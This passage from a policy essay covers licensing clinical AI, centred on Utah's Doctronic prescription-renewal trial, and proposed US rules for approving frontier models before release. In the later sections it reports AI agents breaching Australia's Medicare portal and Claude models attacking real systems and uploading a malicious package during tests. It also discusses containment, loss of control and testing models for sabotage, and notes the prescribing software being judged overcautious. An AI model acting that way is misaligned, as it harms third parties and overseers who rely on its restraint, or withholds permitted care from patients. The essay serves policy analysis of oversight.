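5. *Renewal.* The model retakes updated tests every year, and the licensing board reviews data on its clinical performance.
6. *Discipline.* The board hears complaints. It can put a model on probation, demand a fix, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes what it did.

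The supervising clinician and the institution are liable where the model's licence is restricted or its function is risky. Liability shifts to the developer as the model gains independence, which would happen first in low-risk work. This is fair to clinicians, who cannot prevent an error in a case they never see. But it also gives developers a reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge, because the doctor is then liable. A board would have to watch for supervisors who are there only to take on the developer's liability.

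Morrell and colleagues had earlier used the nurse practitioner as a model for overseeing autonomous AI. The model is appealing because the law already lets nurse practitioners do some things alone and others only under a doctor's supervision.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial that *JAMA Internal Medicine* published with the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called it "a clever thought experiment". They accepted that general models make errors like those humans make, from missing knowledge or poor judgment, but thought existing rules were adequate for many single-purpose tools. They also raised three difficulties: a central body would still have to assess each model's specific risks before use, liability remained "a thorny question", and medical boards might not be able to build the expertise to judge AI.

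The proposal answers the first by leaving assessment before release to the FDA, which would also spare developers from applying to 50 states. Its sliding scale answers the second in principle, although a court would still have to decide how autonomous the model was when it erred. The third is harder to answer because state medical boards would handle complaints under a federal coordinating body, and a board of doctors can recognize a wrong prescription but would struggle to identify the software change that caused it.

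### A federal office and a model bill

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialist examination. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover a defined scope in that clinic and last a year or two. It might let the AI take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.

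Developers' fees would fund the office. States would have to accept its certificates but would keep control of supervision, scope and enforcement. At least 47 states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI in May 2026, according to an opinion piece in STAT (2026), so a single standard would save developers a great deal of work.

The two academic plans differ on what to license. Bressman and colleagues would license the base model, and the authority would then specify its scope, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working*, from Harvard's health law centre (CHLPI). Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where people deploy a model. Bergman's version seems better because two clinics can give the same model different instructions, tools and patients, but it would require many more examinations and trials.

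The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, wants states to move faster. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a kind of licensed healthcare provider called the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The provider would need insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover and patients' informed consent. Whether a product needs a licence would depend on how autonomous it is and how serious the condition is. A second class of licence would recognise FDA-cleared software automatically. The bill also has an "anti-protectionism" finding, aimed at rules that shield existing professions, which would make it harder for a regulator to narrow an AI provider's scope. That could stop a board of doctors from shutting out competitors, as North Carolina's dental board did to teeth whiteners who weren't dentists, but it could also obstruct a restriction that patients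 need.

ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has published its own version, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which separates clinical services from commercial devices. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license these providers, and Idaho legislators have advanced a similar bill, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

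The Cicero bill most directly serves companies and investors. Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026) promises innovators that it will turn clinical AI into "a billable service". Patients could gain too, because insurers have no way to pay for AI without a licence, and companies sell to people who can pay cash. Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union whose healthcare members' jobs are at stake, object that the bill would hand licensed clinicians' responsibilities to machines and weaken protections for patients. The academic plans put more weight on safety but would also benefit large academic health systems, which would run the supervised trials. Developers able to afford the fees and examinations would gain too, because they would face fewer small competitors.

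### Utah's trial with Doctronic

A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for one such company, Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to another 12 months.

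The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of 192 drugs. The list includes statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Patients paid $4 per renewal at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026).

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed drugs, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming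 from an AI. A doctor takes over if the answers don't fit, or whenever the patient or pharmacist asks.

For the first 250 patients in the trial, a Utah doctor checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. These reviews would catch common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the software made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance (0.999^250) of no such mistake in the first phase, and a 29% chance of none in the first two phases combined. Doctronic may also check less than the agreement says, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase will sample only 10% of cases.

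In return, the state agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Injured patients can still sue.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical board learned of the trial only after it had begun. Eleven of the board's 14 members called for the trial's immediate suspension on 20 April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) described renewing a prescription as a task reserved for licensed practitioners because each renewal needs a fresh clinical judgment. Without that judgment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

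The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. This answered the objection to the first phase but not to the later phases, which are the purpose of the trial.

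Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave more support to the board's side. It considered whether the software should need a patient's full medical record, which can show recent blood tests, a pregnancy or a drug that a specialist has stopped. The office observed that ordinary care often doesn't meet that standard either. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber. But the office conceded that a record matters most in long-term illness, which is the care Doctronic's trial covers. It recommended that the company encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free video appointment. A strict requirement might have excluded many of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider.

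The office also wanted flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and similar drugs removed from the list. Patients on three drugs that prevent clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at about 90 days. The memorandum relies on the list's exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also calls for blood tests before patients can keep renewing the clot drugs and a test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. This is inconsistent, and it means the original list was evidently less cautious than its description.

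### Results so far

Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, which is a generous measure because it requires only one doctor's approval. Neither doctor approved the remaining 3% or so, and in the third phase most such renewals would go to the pharmacy without a doctor's review.

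Reviewers thought the software was overcautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had heard of no serious safety incident about three months into the trial, and disagreements between doctors and the software carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user could exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them later. After seven months the trial was still in its first phase, so nobody has yet published evidence on how the software performs when no doctor checks it first.

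Utah has expanded its trials without waiting for that evidence. In April it approved a trial with Legion Health for psychiatric drugs, excluding benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The software must pass a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. By October two more companies, Nolla and August AI, had trials (Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In slides for the medical board, the state asks for help with about 40 further proposals and lists physician-style licensing, with a "digital residency", among the long-term models it is considering (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who advises the state, considers most of Doctronic's listed drugs low-risk but warns that approving one use tends to lead to many others (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting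 with a new role for AI*).

### Is the trial lawful?

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticizes a scheme despite its supervised period and listed scope, mainly because there is no common standard for when an AI is ready. Companies define their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and promise to study performance after deployment. Bressman compares this to American medicine before the Flexner Report, when the quality of medical schools varied widely.

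He also doubts that Utah had the power to do it. Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman replies that software that renews prescriptions meets the FDA's description of a device. Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, likewise argues that a state waiver does not make unproven medical technology lawful under federal law, the Illinois News Bureau reports. The argument may never reach a court, because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company that relied on this could still face enforcement if the agency changed its mind.

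Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off if a state approves. Bressman noted in April 2026 that the bill had not left committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### Examinations and updates

A medical board can infer a lot from a human candidate's examination results because the candidate has also had years of study and clinical training, whereas a model can pass the same examination without either. Bressman now thinks a board-style examination is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because models that excel at test questions may still invent facts, flatter the user or give different answers to the same patient. This weakens the case for Bergman's first requirement, since a pass mark at the human median would probably exclude few leading models. The licensing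 decision would then depend mostly on the supervised period.

In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans aligned with doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video consultations. This result doesn't show that the AI can notice when a long-term drug no longer suits a patient, which is a different skill from agreeing with a doctor on an urgent complaint. Bergman himself cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, as a lesson that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. Better tests would have the model hold long conversations with patients who forget, exaggerate or push for a drug, and would repeat each conversation many times.

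A licence has to specify what happens when the model changes. If systems were retested annually, as Bressman and colleagues suggest, versions that no examiner had tested would be in use for months. A board could license one frozen version, but patients would then miss improvements and urgent fixes. Utah's agreement counts patients but not software versions. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found it overcautious. That change would raise the risk that the first phase measures, and the 91% agreement rate would describe only the earlier version.

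The sensible rule is to match the retesting to the type of update. Any change would trigger an automatic rerun of the written tests, which costs little. A change to the underlying model, or to how readily the system approves prescriptions, would also return it to the phase in which every prescription is reviewed before it goes out. Companies would dislike repeating that phase, which had already lasted seven months for Doctronic. A shorter repeat, focused on cases where the old and new versions disagree, would catch much of the danger with far fewer patients.

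### Who answers, and for how much of the product

Suspending a licence punishes a company only through lost business, so injured patients also need the right to sue. Utah preserved that right, but Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May review, the state told the company to remove the first clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. A licensing board should settle such terms before any patient uses the system, as the Cicero bill tries to do with its insurance requirement. Doctronic says it carries a malpractice policy for its AI. Mello told Stanford Law School that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet brought them a case that raises the question.

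Responsibility would be harder to assign if the licence belonged to a base model that many companies rent. One clinic's careless instructions might cause an error, and suspending the model would also punish every clinic that used it properly. Licensing each deployment, as Bergman proposes, lets a board suspend only the careless clinic's system. If the same error appeared in several clinics, the board would have reason to act against the developer.

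A list of permitted drugs can limit what an AI prescribes even if the developer sells the model for every other use, because a pharmacist should not fill an AI renewal for a drug that is not on the list. But Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats when the company applied, and the agreement expressly does not restrict the company's other services. A patient can therefore ask the company's chatbot whether to stop taking flecainide, even though its prescribing AI is not allowed to renew that drug.

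Doctronic accepted the state's conditions because it wanted pharmacists to fill its orders, which they cannot do for an ordinary chatbot. A developer whose model only gives advice or therapy can usually reach the public without a licence, so it has little reason to put the model through licensing examinations. A state could attract such developers by letting insurers pay only for licensed systems, but this would not affect free chatbots. It could instead forbid unlicensed AI from doing the work, but it would then still have to define therapy.

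## Approving whole systems before release

System approval applies to the whole model however people later use it, so it doesn't require a definition of therapy. Congress has never required such approval, but in 2026 federal officials began clearing individual models in practice. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three competing plans for the most advanced models.

### From a licensing proposal to clearance in practice

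In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above some level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for sophisticated general-purpose models. Neither proposal became law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was milder because developers would not have needed permission to release a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

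The federal government moved towards approving AI systems before release while denying it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

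*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. OpenAI did agree to the request, but Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier had given it good reason to. The think tank's complaint about secrecy is stronger. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August and declined to publish it, so developers cannot know what standard applies, and officials could clear one company's model while holding back a rival's. Five Democratic senators asked that month how the administration judges whether a model is a security risk, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

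Congress was meanwhile working on its own rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

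Senate negotiators considered a stronger power that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers could challenge such a block in federal court. They would also have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In return, states would lose the power to enforce some of their own laws. The negotiators published no text, and they disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, who chairs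 the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer plans that go further: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, because Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised bill.

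### Approval, audits and emergency orders

Journalists and politicians use "licensing" for several of these powers. They differ most in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Rule | Example | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | MONITOR Act | The developer may not release the model |
| Power to block | September's Senate plan | The developer may release it |
| Disclosure | FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer may release it with a published report |
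| Audit | FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer may release it, and outsiders check the company's safety practices |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act, July text | The model stays in use |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than AI systems. The largest developers would have to hire *independent verification organisations* licensed by the government (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Large developers would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model. Registration would require only a fee and details of who owns and runs the company (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so it would not show that a model was safe. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the legislation "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power.

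That power would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding, and would have to justify the order at a hearing. An approval system usually puts that burden on the developer, which must show that the model is safe enough. The difference matters most for a new model, because neither side will have much evidence.

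The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Neither measure gives an official the final decision on a release.

### What an approval law has to settle

A legislature that chose approval would first have to decide which models need it. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. A smaller model that turned out to be dangerous would therefore stay outside the law until Congress acted.

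The law would also have to specify what examiners test for. The FRONTIER Act addresses models that help make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape their developer's control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave harmful advice to thousands of depressed users, one at a time, would not meet this definition. Approval on these terms would therefore not replace a rule on AI therapy, even though the examiners would be testing the same model.

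The plans differ on who should do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations. Companies that hire their own examiners have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The July FRONTIER Act is meant to counter this by requiring auditors to be independent of the industry and letting the government revoke their licences if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. It seems right that government testers would be more independent of the companies, but they answer to the president, so government testing needs published standards and access to the courts more than private testing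 does.

The standard in the July FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is ten. No test can measure such small probabilities reliably, so two careful examiners could reach opposite decisions from the same results. The SAFE AI Act would instead require models to meet safety standards set by the government, which would be easier to apply, but someone would have to write them.

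Finally, the law needs a rule for updates. The July FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a fresh risk assessment. Examples include publishing the weights or adding a feature. This wording does not clearly cover further training that makes a model more reckless but leaves the product looking the same. Officials would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. Under an approval system, the same definition would determine whether a company had to stop and wait, so developers would contest it much harder.

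### Harm that nobody assigned

A task list restricts work that somebody wants done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). A law reserving medical work for doctors would not have applied, because the agent was not practising medicine. Adding "breaking into government systems" to a list of forbidden tasks would repeat existing law, and it would not have stopped an agent that nobody had told to do it.

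Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had assigned the models hacking tasks and told them that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so they attacked targets the testers had not intended. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

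Recklessness of this kind can appear in any task, just as sycophancy can appear in any conversation, so system approval can address it in ways a task list cannot. Examiners could give a model ordinary coding, research and office tasks, plant signs that it had strayed outside its permitted area, and see whether it stopped. They could refuse to approve a model that carried on, even if it had done every assigned task well.

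Such tests might still have missed these incidents. Anthropic's models did the damage while testers were examining them, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The incidents could have served as evidence in a release decision, but preventing them would have required better *containment*, the barriers that keep a model under test away from outside systems. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after a separate incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding containment rules to the act.

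Whether release approval would have applied to the agent in the Medicare breach depends on where the agent was running. Release approval would not cover an agent that OpenAI was using internally, although the SAFE AI Act would also require testing before internal use. Even if examiners had tested the agent before release, they would have needed luck to see a rare fault. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system once in every million tasks. Examiners who watched 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing a break-in (1 − 0.999999^10,000). Over ten million tasks for customers, the agent would break in about ten times. Examiners can improve their odds by testing situations likely to make the agent misbehave, but they have to think of those situations first.

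Fast reporting might have done more for Australia. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident, including "loss of control" of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. But the bill does not define loss of control, and developers would report to the US Commerce Department, which would not have to tell the Australian government.

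### Objections to approval

Critics say that there is no accepted test of whether a general-purpose model is safe. Their case is supported by Wang and colleagues' argument that good benchmark scores reveal little about performance in a particular job. Supporters can answer that examiners need only look for a few specific dangers, such as useful help with a biological weapon, and refuse models that show them. This would make approval more workable but narrower. Passing would mean only that examiners had not found those dangers, and customers might take government approval to mean much more.

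Delay is the most predictable drawback. Patients, researchers and businesses would wait for a useful model, and a long wait would also strengthen a developer's free-speech challenge. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would limit delay with a deadline. Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were late. If CAISI were understaffed, developers could therefore release models before testing was finished. If missing the deadline instead meant refusal, the same staff shortage could halt the whole industry. A fixed deadline, with one extension that officials had to justify to a court, would be a reasonable compromise. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to reported clearance in 12 days, which suggests that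 approval can be quick, though it may have been quick because officials had no published standard to apply.

Small companies fear that only their largest competitors could afford an examination. Setting high thresholds for examination would resolve most of this concern. The July FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding audits for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, and such companies can pay for testing. Favouritism is harder to prevent. A government that approves every major release can delay a company that criticises it, and the threat of delay alone may lead a company to change its model's answers. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Disclosure and judicial review would reduce this risk, but a company with a product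 ready to sell may choose to comply rather than sue.

An American approval law would also have limited effect abroad. Foreign companies such as China's DeepSeek develop advanced models and can publish the weights without American approval. If only American companies had to wait for approval, some customers would switch to foreign models. Supporters can reply that American developers have a clear lead, so examining their models first would give governments and companies some warning of what others will soon be able to build.

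Open-weight models are also the best argument for approval over emergency powers. The commerce secretary could order OpenAI to suspend a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so a domestic regulator doesn't have much control after publication. A legislature could require approval only for publishing the weights of the most capable models and rely on audits and emergency orders for the rest. This would avoid delaying most releases, but would somewhat disadvantage the clinics and researchers who benefit from open weights.

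### Regulating the company instead

Safety also depends on how people use a model and what they connect it to. An agent that is harmless without internet access may cause damage with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favor regulating large developers, conclude that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se".

Their case against model thresholds starts with SB 1047, a California bill that would have used 10^26 operations of training computation to identify dangerous models. After the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to reason about a question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could still beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Training computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed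 training runs or the computation used to create artificial training data.

A legislature could instead cover any model that shows dangerous abilities. But developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, and the public currently relies on developers to find and disclose most of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. The government can approve a drug as a product because nothing its maker does after it leaves the factory normally makes it more dangerous. In banking, the government supervises the company, since a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank changes how it operates. Frontier AI resembles banking in this respect. A company may hold one model that is a skilled agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass an examination, but a thief or a careless employee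 could combine them.

Under company regulation, a developer would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangers in all its systems. It would also report before any decision likely to raise the risk substantially, whether that decision involved a "new" model, an update or new tools. This solves the problem of defining an update much better than the FRONTIER Act does. Company regulation also covers internal use and the containment of models under test, which release approval can miss.

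Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among five to ten developers. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to small developers.

Their proposal specifies whom to regulate but leaves open how strictly, from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Company regulation can therefore include approval of some decisions, and the July FRONTIER Act already combines a model threshold with tests of revenue and spending. On balance, supervising companies is a better foundation than approving models, because most of the incidents and risks described here depend on what a developer does before or after release. But if the regulator can't refuse, a company that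 profits from going ahead makes the final decision. Adding approval is most justified where the decision can't be reversed, such as releasing open weights.

### Limits on using AI for AI research

Some people also want a task rule for severe risk. AI systems now help design and train their successors, and a faulty or deceptive model could pass on its defects faster than people could find them. A limit on using AI for AI research would address this during development, before a release rule applies.

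Anthropic is trying a small version of this approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, or work to make AI more capable. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment.

The wait gives testers two weeks to study a model before it can influence its successor. They could check, for example, whether the model sabotages code or hides mistakes when it works on training software. Two weeks would be enough to run many automated tests, but probably not to find a fault that appears only in projects lasting months. A waiting period also doesn't set a standard the model must meet, so if testers find something worrying, the company still has to decide what to do.

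A 14-day wait will not slow progress much. Suppose a company replaces its model every 90 days, and each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. Over those 90 days, the company would do as much research as the old model would have supported in 108 days (90 × 1.2) with no wait, or in 105.2 days (14 + 76 × 1.2) with a 14-day wait, which is about 2.6% less. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that even this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The benefit of the 14-day wait therefore has to come from what testers learn.

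The boundary of the task is as unclear as that of therapy. Faster training software helps both safety researchers and those trying to build a more powerful model. An engineer might ask the new model to fix an ordinary bug that is delaying a training run. Anthropic can decide such cases for itself, but a law would have to define the boundary for competitors, who have a strong incentive to call their work maintenance or safety research.

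Enforcement is easier than with therapy, though, because the work needs large amounts of computing power that the company controls. The company can deny a new model access to the training machines and keep records for an inspector to check later. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing a model, and keep specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". They think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on computing power would be fairly easy to verify, but the oversight requirement would have the usual weakness of human sign-off. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect, while developers replace their models within months.

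A more cautious bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do such research but would not limit that research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. International coordination matters because a company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't, and a national limit would leave foreign developers free to continue.
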